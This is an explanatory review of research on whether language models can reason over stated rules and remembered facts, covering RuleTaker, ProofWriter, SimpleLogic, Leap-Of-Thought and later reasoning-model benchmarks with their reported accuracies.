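# Training language models to reason over implicit knowledge and explicit statements

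## What does it mean to reason over stated and remembered knowledge?

A language model, a computer program that predicts text, can answer a question using facts it learned from its training text and facts or rules that a user writes into the question. Reasoning over both means reaching a conclusion that neither source supports alone.

*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a whale. A user asks a model whether a whale has a belly button, and the model wrongly answers no. The user then adds, "A mammal has a belly button". To get the answer right, the model has to combine this sentence with a fact the user left out, that a whale is a mammal, which can only come from training. The user's sentence is an explicit statement, a fact or rule that the model receives in its input. The fact that a whale is a mammal is implicit knowledge, which the model holds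 in its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and can use even though the input does not state it.

The aim is much older than language models. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve simply by making statements to it. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. McCarthy planned to write this knowledge in a formal language. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) describe translating knowledge into such a language as a major obstacle to this line of research.

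### How a language model produces an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 forward passes.

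Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first updates each list with information from other positions. For example, the list for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. The parameters govern both steps. The original version of BERT, from 2018, has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

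A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. If it has to answer immediately, it must therefore find and combine the relevant facts in a single pass through those layers.

### How facts get into the parameters

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right words more probable. The model learns facts through this process, although nobody enters them one at a time. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers". A model that learns to predict the last word has learned something about what roses and dahlias are.

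Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that a language model might replace a database of facts. They had pre-trained models fill the gap in sentences like "Dante was born in ___". On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, an online database, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases. A conventional fact-extraction program reached 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to contain the facts and help in matching names to the right entities. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as between countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on relations with many possible answers. Only the expected word counted as correct, so BERT was marked wrong for completing "Birds have ___" with "wings" instead of "feathers". Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might succeed only because certain names often occur together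 in text.

Later researchers have tried to measure how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across studies and cites evidence that much of the storage is in the feed-forward layers. Li estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, since it could be any of some 500 years. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, storing that year takes the capacity of two to five parameters.

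Li argues that better training methods fit more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but not more arbitrary facts, because a model can't derive something like the year a university opened from general principles. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement in factual recall over time after accounting for model size. A small recent model may therefore reason better than a large old one but still lack a fact needed to answer a question.

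A model may store a fact but fail to recall it when a question calls for it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model might be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name the band when given the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning.

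The high figure for storage is probably due in part to the choice of Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text. Models store a smaller share of more obscure facts. Li asked models for the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, along with one checkable detail of that person's work, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer reliably. A model can therefore fail on a question like the one about the whale for at least three reasons: it never stored the fact, it stored the fact but did not recall it, or it recalled the fact but did not combine it with the user's rule.

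### Fine-tuning, classifiers and text generators

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it changes the model's parameters. A sentence in the input does not change them, and it affects the model only while it remains there.

Both research groups of 2020 fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Unlike today's chatbots, these models are pre-trained to predict hidden words in a sentence from the text on both sides, and Jurafsky and Martin note that people do not use them to write text. To judge a claim with RoBERTa, researchers place a special marker at the start of the input and attach a small classifier above the last layer. The classifier turns the numbers at the marker's position into a probability that the claim is true. Judging a claim takes one forward pass. If half the claims in a test are true, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

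Models such as GPT-5 read from left to right and generate text. They answer questions because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". These models can also write other text before the answer, which RoBERTa with its classifier cannot do.

### Hops, and where the steps take place

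A hop is one step of inference that uses one fact. The whale question needs two hops, from whale to mammal and from mammal to belly button. The model remembers the fact for one hop and reads the rule for the other. "Who is the spouse of the singer of Imagine?" also needs two hops, but the model has to remember both facts, that John Lennon sang "Imagine" and that he married Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two hops but isn't named in the question.

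To name the spouse of the singer of Imagine, a language model can first write "The singer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then answer. Such intermediate steps form a chain of thought. Writing them down turns a remembered fact into a stated one, because Lennon's name is now in the text that the model processes on its next forward pass. In latent reasoning, the model answers without writing any steps, so the network has to identify Lennon in some of its layers and find his spouse in later ones.

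The word "implicit" has two easily confused uses in this field. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, use "implicit reasoning" for latent reasoning, in which the model doesn't write out its steps, and "explicit reasoning" for a written chain of thought. The terms "implicit knowledge" and "explicit statements" describe whether facts are remembered by the model or stated in the input. RoBERTa, for example, reasons latently even when its input states every fact it needs.

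### Closed and open worlds

Closed-world reasoning treats the input as complete, so any claim that the input neither states nor implies is false. Clark and colleagues trained their RuleTaker models on puzzles of this sort. In one puzzle, Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so Bob is green. Under another rule, anyone who is young and round is kind. The puzzle doesn't give Bob's age, so the correct answer to whether he is kind is "false", although outside the puzzle most people would say that they cannot tell.

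Under the same assumption, a rule can apply because a statement is missing. In another puzzle, the rabbit eats the bald eagle, and anyone who eats the bald eagle but not the rabbit is furry. The puzzle contains no statement that the rabbit eats itself, so the rabbit is furry. Logicians call this negation as failure.

In open-world reasoning, a statement missing from the input can be true or false, and outside knowledge may settle which. The whale question requires this kind of reasoning. If the model treated the input as complete, "A mammal has a belly button" would not apply to whales, and the answer would stay "false". Training only on closed-world puzzles rewards that answer whenever a premise is missing.

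### Systematic reasoning and how to test for it

One right answer about a whale is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model may have guessed or the answer may have been in its training text. Researchers look for systematic reasoning, which means applying an inference rule wherever its premises hold, regardless of the entities and wording. In the whale example, the rule is that if A is a kind of B, and B has property P, then A has property P. A model that reasons systematically should apply the same rule to salmon and toucans. It can still reach a false conclusion if it has stored a false premise, such as "a whale is a fish."

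The demand for systematicity comes from a dispute in cognitive science. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. They pointed out that native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John. A person who had memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that native speakers do not have such gaps because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts.

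Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence naming two shoppers, and from one naming four, can also infer it from one naming three. In the networks they considered, each complex thought had its own unit with no internal parts. Such a network could draw the inference with three or five names and fail with four or six. They accepted that someone could build a network without these gaps, but they wanted to know what mechanism would ensure it.

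O'Reilly and colleagues (2014), in a chapter of *The Architecture of Cognition*, argued that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, but that neural theories had yet to explain the systematicity it does have. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument does not carry over directly to transformers, which build their representation of a sentence from tokens that recur in many other sentences. But pre-training does not guarantee systematic inference, so researchers have to test whether a given model has gaps.

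Their tests differ in how far the questions depart from the training examples. The mildest test uses new examples of a familiar kind. Clark and colleagues kept every set of facts and rules in the test data out of the training data, but they drew the people's names from a single pool of ten, so a model could pass by learning patterns specific to names such as Alan and Bob. Testing on new entities prevents this. Talmor and colleagues kept the subjects and objects in their test on classes and properties out of its training set.

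Longer chains are harder still. Clark and colleagues trained one model on questions that need at most three steps, then tested it on questions that need four or five, which a procedure limited to three steps could not answer. The hardest test requires new combinations of skills. Talmor and colleagues trained a model on counting and on class membership in separate examples, then asked it questions that require both. New entities, longer chains and new combinations all make a test out-of-distribution, meaning that its questions differ in a specified way from the training examples. A model that passes one of these tests may still fail another. For example, it may handle unfamiliar animals but fail at the fourth step of a chain.

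## Can a transformer learn to apply rules given in plain sentences?

To combine a stated rule with a remembered fact, a model must be able to apply a stated rule. Clark and colleagues tested that skill with RuleTaker, a collection of puzzles that state every fact and rule the answer requires. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether claims about these puzzles were true, and it judged about 99% of them correctly. Researchers still disagree about whether the model learned to apply rules or found another way to predict the answers.

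### How the puzzles work

A computer program first writes each puzzle in a formal notation. It picks a few characters and properties, then randomly generates 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. A fact either gives a character a property, as in is(Alan, Big), or relates two characters, as in eats(Dog, Rabbit). A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. The program applies the rules to the facts repeatedly until nothing new follows (forward chaining), which determines the correct answer to every possible question. It then uses templates to turn the puzzle into English.

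Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, give an example. Slightly simplified, its facts are that Charlie is blue, Charlie is big, Erin is young and Dave is white. It has four rules:

- Blue people are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- People who are both big and young are quiet.
- People who are young but not kind are big.

The question "Is Charlie quiet?" has a proof depth of 3 because its proof applies three rules in sequence. Charlie is blue, so he is kind. He is kind, so he is young. He is young and big, so he is quiet. A claim already stated in the puzzle, such as "Charlie is big", has depth 0. If a claim has several proofs, its depth is that of the shallowest one.

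Erin's case depends on the closed-world assumption. She is young, and nothing in the puzzle implies that she is kind, so she counts as not kind. The last rule then implies that she is big, and anyone big and young is quiet, so Erin is quiet. If the puzzle also stated that Erin is blue, she would be kind, the last rule would no longer apply to her, and "Erin is quiet" would become false. A solver therefore has to work out everyone who is kind before using a rule about people who are not. The program discards puzzles in which this order would be circular.

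For each puzzle, the program picks provable claims at every depth up to a chosen limit and negates other provable claims to get false ones. It also adds claims that have no proof and inserts "not" into half of them, which makes those true. So about half the answers are true, and the word "not" in a question does not reveal the answer.

### Training on short chains and testing on long ones

Clark and colleagues built five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. They trained one model on each and tested all five on the deepest set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

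| Greatest depth in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The main evidence that RoBERTa learned something general comes from the model trained to depth 3, which answered 97.6% of the five-step questions correctly even though its training questions needed at most three steps. The model trained to depth 2 answered only 37.2% correctly. Some scores fall far below the 50% that guessing would give because most deep questions in the test are true claims, and a model trained only on looking up facts had learned to label every unstated claim false.

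Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences from the puzzles, one at a time. When a deleted sentence was essential to the proof of a true claim, the answer should have changed to false. It did so 81% of the time, and in the remaining cases the model still answered "true". When the sentence was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. The model therefore used the right sentences in most cases.

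Tests on unfamiliar wording gave mixed results. On a hand-written puzzle about which birds can fly, which used new vocabulary, every model trained to depth 1 or more scored at least 97.5%. On the largest set of rules about electrical circuits, the model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%, while the one trained to depth 5 scored 76.7%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a type of unmet rule that was very rare in the training data. When crowdworkers rewrote the puzzles in freer English, accuracy fell to 66.6%, but training on other rewritten puzzles raised it to 98.8%.

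RoBERTa's pre-training also contributed. Clark and colleagues replaced each word in the puzzles with a random word, using the same replacement throughout. This preserved the logic but broke the grammar. After training on such puzzles to depth 3, RoBERTa scored 83.3%, compared with 99.3% on the original English.

### Writing a proof one step at a time

RoBERTa with its classifier outputs only a verdict. To get a proof as well, Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text-generating transformer with 11 billion parameters, on the same kind of puzzle. They built two versions of their system, ProofWriter.

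The all-at-once version writes the answer and then the whole proof. In each run, the iterative version draws one new conclusion from the puzzle and names the rule and facts that support it. A program adds the conclusion to the puzzle and runs the model again until it outputs "None", then checks whether the claim is among the conclusions. In the example above, one run can add "Charlie is kind", the next "Charlie is young" and a later one "Charlie is quiet".

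The iterative version was trained on full solutions split into single steps. A puzzle with three possible conclusions became four training examples. The first contained the original puzzle, and each later one added one conclusion, so the last contained all three and its correct output was "None".

Both versions did well on proofs of the same length as those in training. But when Tafjord and colleagues trained them on puzzles of depth 3 and tested them at depth 5, the all-at-once version answered 72.9% of the questions correctly and gave a fully correct proof for 27.4%. The iterative version reached 98.9% and 87.8%.

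The iterative version handles deeper proofs because the model solves only a one-step problem in each run. By the time it needs the fact that Charlie is young, that sentence is already in its input, like any other fact. A deeper proof just takes more runs. The all-at-once version outputs its answer before its proof, so it can't use the written proof to reach the answer. It has to work out all five steps inside the network, as RoBERTa does.

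Errors in the iterative version can still build up, but slowly. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step chain succeeds about 95% of the time. Another drawback is that the model derives everything it can before the program looks for the answer. Each conclusion also makes the puzzle longer, and T5 accepts at most 512 tokens by default.

The all-at-once result also weakens the case that RoBERTa generalises to deeper questions than it was trained on. After training on questions of up to three steps, RoBERTa scored 97.6% on five-step questions, while the much larger T5 scored 72.9%. The comparison is not exact, because Tafjord and colleagues corrected some errors in the data and T5 also had to learn to write proofs. Even so, success at unseen depths seems to depend on details of the training set-up.

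Tafjord and colleagues gave T5 a puzzle and an unprovable claim and trained it to list every fact that would, on its own, make the claim provable. Its list was exactly right about 94% of the time. They suggested applying this skill to a model that draws on implicit knowledge. If the model has used a rule about mammals to conclude that a whale has a belly button, the system could identify the missing fact, that a whale is a mammal, and then write out the full proof.

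### The case that the model learned something else

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, make the most detailed argument against treating such scores as evidence of reasoning. They designed a task, SimpleLogic, that is simple enough to make a model's failure hard to excuse. Every puzzle concerns one person, Alice, and uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Rules have one to three conditions, and the word "not" never occurs. The task is to determine whether a claim follows from the facts and rules, which takes at most six steps.

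Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can solve the task, using parameters they set by hand rather than by training. In their construction, the first layer sorts the words into facts, rules and the question. Each later layer performs one step of forward chaining, marking as true any adjective whose conditions the previous layer has established. The last layer also passes the answer to the position from which the classifier reads it. A model with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 steps, so the standard 12-layer BERT can handle ten. The hand-set model solved every SimpleLogic problem.

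They then trained an ordinary BERT on random puzzles generated in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and computes which claims follow. The labels-first method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. Each training set was part of a collection of 560,000 puzzles.

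| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that performs forward chaining should do equally well on both kinds of puzzle, since both use the same rules of logic, but BERT did well only on the kind it had trained on. Training on both kinds at once did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues changed the labels-first method slightly, so that claims tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

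Their explanation is that BERT learned statistical features, properties of a puzzle that correlate with the answer without determining it. The number of rules is one of them. Suppose that a puzzle has only three adjectives, blue, kind and quiet. It states that Alice is blue and asks whether she is quiet. Six rules of the form "blue people are kind" are possible, and a generator picks some of them at random. Alice is quiet if the selection includes "blue people are quiet", or if it includes both "blue people are kind" and "kind people are quiet". Counting every possible selection gives the following:

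| Number of rules | Possible selections | Selections that make Alice quiet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

In a dataset with equally many puzzles of each size, a program that answers "yes" whenever a puzzle has three or more rules is right 79% of the time, without reading any of them. In SimpleLogic, an extra rule can make more claims provable but never fewer, so the number of rules correlates with the answer in almost any dataset not designed to avoid this. In Zhang and colleagues' rules-first data, the claim was true in 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

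To test whether BERT used this cue, they built a version of the rules-first data in which true and false claims were equally common at each number of rules, up to 80. The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced puzzles. A new model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the labels-first test, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

Balancing one feature helped, but most of the gap remained. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other features, such as the number of facts or the average length of the rules. Balancing many features at once soon becomes impractical. Among the rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% of the claims are true. Balancing that group means keeping the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones and discarding the other 98.2%, so the generator would have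 to produce about 56 times as many puzzles.

The experiment shows that BERT was not doing correct forward chaining, but it does not show that BERT only counted things. The model trained on rules-first puzzles still scored 96.0% at depth 3 on the labels-first test. It may have learned a method that works for short proofs and relied more on correlations as proofs grew longer.

The rule-counting cue also doesn't explain the RuleTaker results. RuleTaker has roughly equal numbers of true and false claims about each puzzle, so the number of rules barely helps predict the answer. An extra fact can also make a RuleTaker claim false, as with Erin. The model could still be using other cues that depend on both the question and the puzzle.

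### Harder rules and altered puzzles

A claim with a five-step proof may also have a two-step proof that nobody noticed, which would make the puzzle easier than its label suggests. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, checked for this in ProofWriter, a dataset that extends RuleTaker, by computing which steps appear in every possible proof of a claim. The depth-5 problems required 4.74 such steps on average, so their stated depth is almost entirely genuine. Problems with the same label in FLD×2, another well-known logic dataset, required only about two. Juran and colleagues also found that ProofWriter lacks variety. Between 85% and 90% of the facts in its puzzles are never needed, and its depth-5 questions use only 42 different combinations of rule types.

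A deep proof can also be easy to find. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, ran a standard theorem prover on RuleTaker puzzles and found that it typically solved them without trying out any assumptions. They wanted problems that force a solver to guess and backtrack, so they turned to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether all the sentences in a set can be true at once. In one of their sentences, for example, carrots without steak require apples. Such problems are easy when there are few sentences for the number of items, because almost any choice works, and when there are very many, because contradictions appear quickly. The hard ones lie in between, where about half the sets are satisfiable.

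Richardson and Sabharwal used this method to generate hard puzzles in the style of RuleTaker. Models trained on the original puzzles did much worse on the hard ones. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.6% and T5's from 97.5% to 57.7%, where chance is 50%. Training on hard puzzles helped considerably. A T5 model trained on food puzzles with 5 to 12 items averaged 93.4% on new puzzles of those sizes, but it scored 80.7% on hard puzzles with 20 items and 51.8% on those with 50. Transformers can evidently learn to solve harder puzzles than RuleTaker's, but in these experiments their accuracy fell as the puzzles grew.

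Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, looked for small changes to RuleTaker puzzles that would mislead a trained model. They trained a second network to delete sentences, negate the question, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact. For example, "Dave is big" could become "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big" in a puzzle where Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. After every change, a logic program recomputed the correct answer. Two existing methods that swap words appeared to fool the model more than 80% of the time, but only 10% and 22% of their attempts caused real errors once the labels were corrected.

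Their method produced real errors in 28.6% of attempts against RoBERTa-large, compared with 10.4% for random changes of the same types. The errors showed that the model was weaker on rules that apply to everyone than on rules about a named character. Training on the altered puzzles improved the model, so the weakness came at least partly from gaps in the original data.

Learning one kind of logic puzzle also helped little with other kinds. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023), BERT- and RoBERTa-type models trained on one logic dataset did far worse on other datasets than models trained on those datasets directly. Training on SimpleLogic brought no improvement on the other datasets.

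### Matching familiar pieces of a solution

Statistical features such as the number of rules describe the whole puzzle. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different shortcut, in which the model recognises parts of a solution it has seen before. They studied multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and represented each solution as a graph of small computations. For example, multiplying 7 by 49 takes several steps: compute 7 × 9 = 63, write down 3 and carry 6, compute 7 × 4 = 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

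Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the intermediate steps, and when they kept training long after its accuracy levelled off. The partial computations in test problems the model got right had appeared much more often in the training data than those in problems it got wrong.

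This is a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3 to see how it reached its answers. But another finding supports their account. The training data had no multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, and 82.3% of the correct answers to these problems came with at least one error in the working. A model that followed its own steps would usually have reached a wrong answer after such an error.

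They also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long problems. If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, it completes *n* steps without error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate, it has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without error. The result assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake, so it applies less well to models that check and correct their work. Long chains are still possible when ε is small enough, which is how ProofWriter's iterative version reached depth 5, whereas writing out steps did not enable GPT-3 to solve larger problems. ProofWriter's task was probably easier to learn, because a program ran the loop and the model had to supply only one inference per run.

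### Replies, and the models of 2025 and 2026

Some later experiments succeeded where Zhang and colleagues' BERT failed. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), transformers learned to solve satisfiability problems by writing out their steps. They were nearly perfect on formulas from sources other than the training data, as long as the number of variables stayed in the same range. In one test set, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differed by a single token, so the models could hardly have relied on a cue like the number of rules. Writing out steps gave these models an advantage over BERT, which must answer in one pass.

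Models can also solve longer chains of reasoning than those in their training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and receives a reward, in this case only for the final answer. A transformer trained on chains of at most four steps solved chains of up to eleven. According to the paper's theory, this requires training data with enough easy examples.

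Other results are harder to count as replies to the objection. The model in *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) passes its internal state through the same block of layers an average of 5.2 times before it answers. It scored 97.6% on RuleTaker without writing any steps, but RoBERTa had already scored higher in 2020, and the objection concerns puzzles from a different source. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), models trained on logical formulas handled most new combinations of operators, but standard transformers failed when "not" applied to an operator they had never seen it with, even in the simplest formulas.

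Juran and colleagues conclude that variety matters in practical training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on equal-sized collections of logic problems. Models trained on a mix of proof depths and problem types did best on unfamiliar tests, while those trained only on deep proofs learned to abstain. Ensuring that every step in a proof was necessary made surprisingly little difference.

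Current reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can solve puzzles as deep as RuleTaker's without fine-tuning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight of them on problems in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. All eight solved almost all the shallow problems. At depth 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 97.8%.

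Accuracy fell as the proofs deepened. Most of the eight models were close to the 50% chance level beyond depth 10, while GPT-5.5, the best of them, still scored 67% at depth 20. The work grows faster than the depth because rules often have two or more conditions, each of which needs its own proof. The text therefore roughly doubles with every two levels, from about 350 tokens at depth 4 to 62,000 at depth 22. The model has to check all of it, because an unprovable query may differ from a provable one by a single altered fact.

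To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked the four open models questions of different depths about the same texts of about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with short texts, so length and depth each lowered accuracy.

The models mostly erred by rejecting provable queries. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, usually because it reported that a fact was missing when it was in the text. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. Al-Negheimish and colleagues capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, and a higher cap might raise the scores. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

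### What pre-training alone teaches

The models discussed so far were either fine-tuned on logic puzzles or given extensive further training as reasoning models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) examined what a model can do with stated facts after pre-training alone. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others used alternatives to attention that need less compute.

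In his two-hop test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of three other people to one of them by birth year (for example, Bob was born in the same year as Ann). The prompt ends with "Bob was born in the year of", and the model has to complete it straight away. Picking one of the three years at random is correct 33.3% of the time.

Almost every model stayed within five points of that figure. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that lead when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. The models could read the facts but struggled with the extra hop. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, all of them answered at least 99.1% of the questions correctly without background text, and the transformers did about as well with 500 tokens of it.

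RoBERTa's large version answered five-step questions almost perfectly with about 355 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Allen-Zhu's largest models, so size cannot be what held those models back. Zhang and colleagues' BERT, whose parameters were set by hand, also shows that 12 layers are enough for ten steps if the parameters have the right values. The difference comes from training. RoBERTa was trained on 70,000 questions from a single generator, most of which it could answer only by combining sentences or by finding cues that worked equally well. Web text seldom requires a model to combine two nearby sentences without writing anything in between, so pre-training does little to teach the skill.

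Allen-Zhu's work on much smaller models supports this explanation. A transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained on artificial data rich in multi-hop questions, quickly learned to answer them almost perfectly. He recommends mixing such examples into pre-training early, because he expects later training to sharpen existing skills more readily than it adds new ones. The 2020 experiments show that fine-tuning can add this skill, at least for puzzles that resemble the training data. The resemblance may have to be close, since Zhang and colleagues' BERT fell nearly to chance on the deepest questions when the same kinds of rules were sampled differently.

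## Can a model join a stated rule to a fact it remembers?

RuleTaker's puzzles state every fact the answer requires, but Talmor and colleagues left one out of their questions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on questions about classes and their properties, then gave it rules such as "A mammal has a belly button" without the fact that a whale is a mammal. RoBERTa answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65.2% when they withheld the rules as well. The gap is good evidence that RoBERTa combined what it read with what it remembered. However, word association may account for part of the gap, and later researchers found flaws in the test data.

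### A first test with two separate skills

Talmor and colleagues began by fine-tuning RoBERTa on two datasets at once. The model learned to apply stated rules from 100,000 RuleTaker questions. Another 50,000 questions came from Twenty Questions, a yes-or-no dataset with questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?", which the model had to answer from memory. The training questions did not require both skills together.

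In the test, the model judged claims of the form "Chen would like to buy a [animal]" after reading what size of animal Chen wanted and that it must not be a fish. The model had to remember how big each animal is and which ones are fish. It was right 91.6% of the time over 24 pairs of animals.

The two skills had apparently combined without training on the combination. But the test had only 24 pairs, and Talmor and colleagues called the procedure "alchemy". They wanted to train a model on one chosen type of inference and be able to explain its failures.

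### How to build a question with a missing fact

Their raw material came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. A program draws facts from them as triples, such as (chicken, has, feathers), and turns these into sentences with hand-written templates. It builds a question whose answer is "true" as follows:

1. It picks a hypernym statement, which places something in a broader class: "A whale is a mammal."
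2. It picks a property of that class: "A mammal has a belly button."
3. It combines the two into the claim that the model must judge: "A whale has a belly button."
4. It adds four distractors. One denies the same property of another class ("A fish does not have a belly button"), and one separates the whale from that class ("A whale is not a fish"). The other two are a random statement about whales and a random statement about belly buttons.

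The program then makes a matching question whose answer is "false", so half of all claims are true. It starts from the statement about fish, finds a member of that class and produces the claim "A salmon has a belly button". The statement about fish is now the one needed to answer the question, and the statement about mammals is a distractor.

The test needs both competing properties. A NeurIPS reviewer of Talmor and colleagues' paper explained why, using the example of whether a cocker spaniel has four legs. If the input says only that a dog has four legs, a model can copy that answer without knowing what a cocker spaniel is. If the input also says that a crow does not have four legs, the model has to know whether a cocker spaniel is a dog or a crow.

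To test implicit knowledge, Talmor and colleagues deleted the hypernym statements from the input. They also deleted them from half of the 30,906 training examples. Without the deletions in training, RoBERTa answered "false" whenever a necessary hypernym was missing, as a closed-world reasoner would, and did no better than guessing. Deleting the statements from half the training examples makes memory useful, because otherwise a model can always find the hypernym in its input.

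### What RoBERTa got right

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Claim alone" is the hypothesis-only baseline, in which the model sees the claim but none of the supporting statements.

| Model and training data | Tested on | Claim alone | Hypernyms or parts stated | Hypernyms or parts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypernym questions | Hypernyms | 65.2 | 99.7 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, hypernym questions | Meronyms | 70.8 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
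| RoBERTa, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | Hypernyms | 65.4 | 98.4 | 79.1 |
| ESIM, hypernym questions | Hypernyms | 61.3 | 79.8 | 76.1 |

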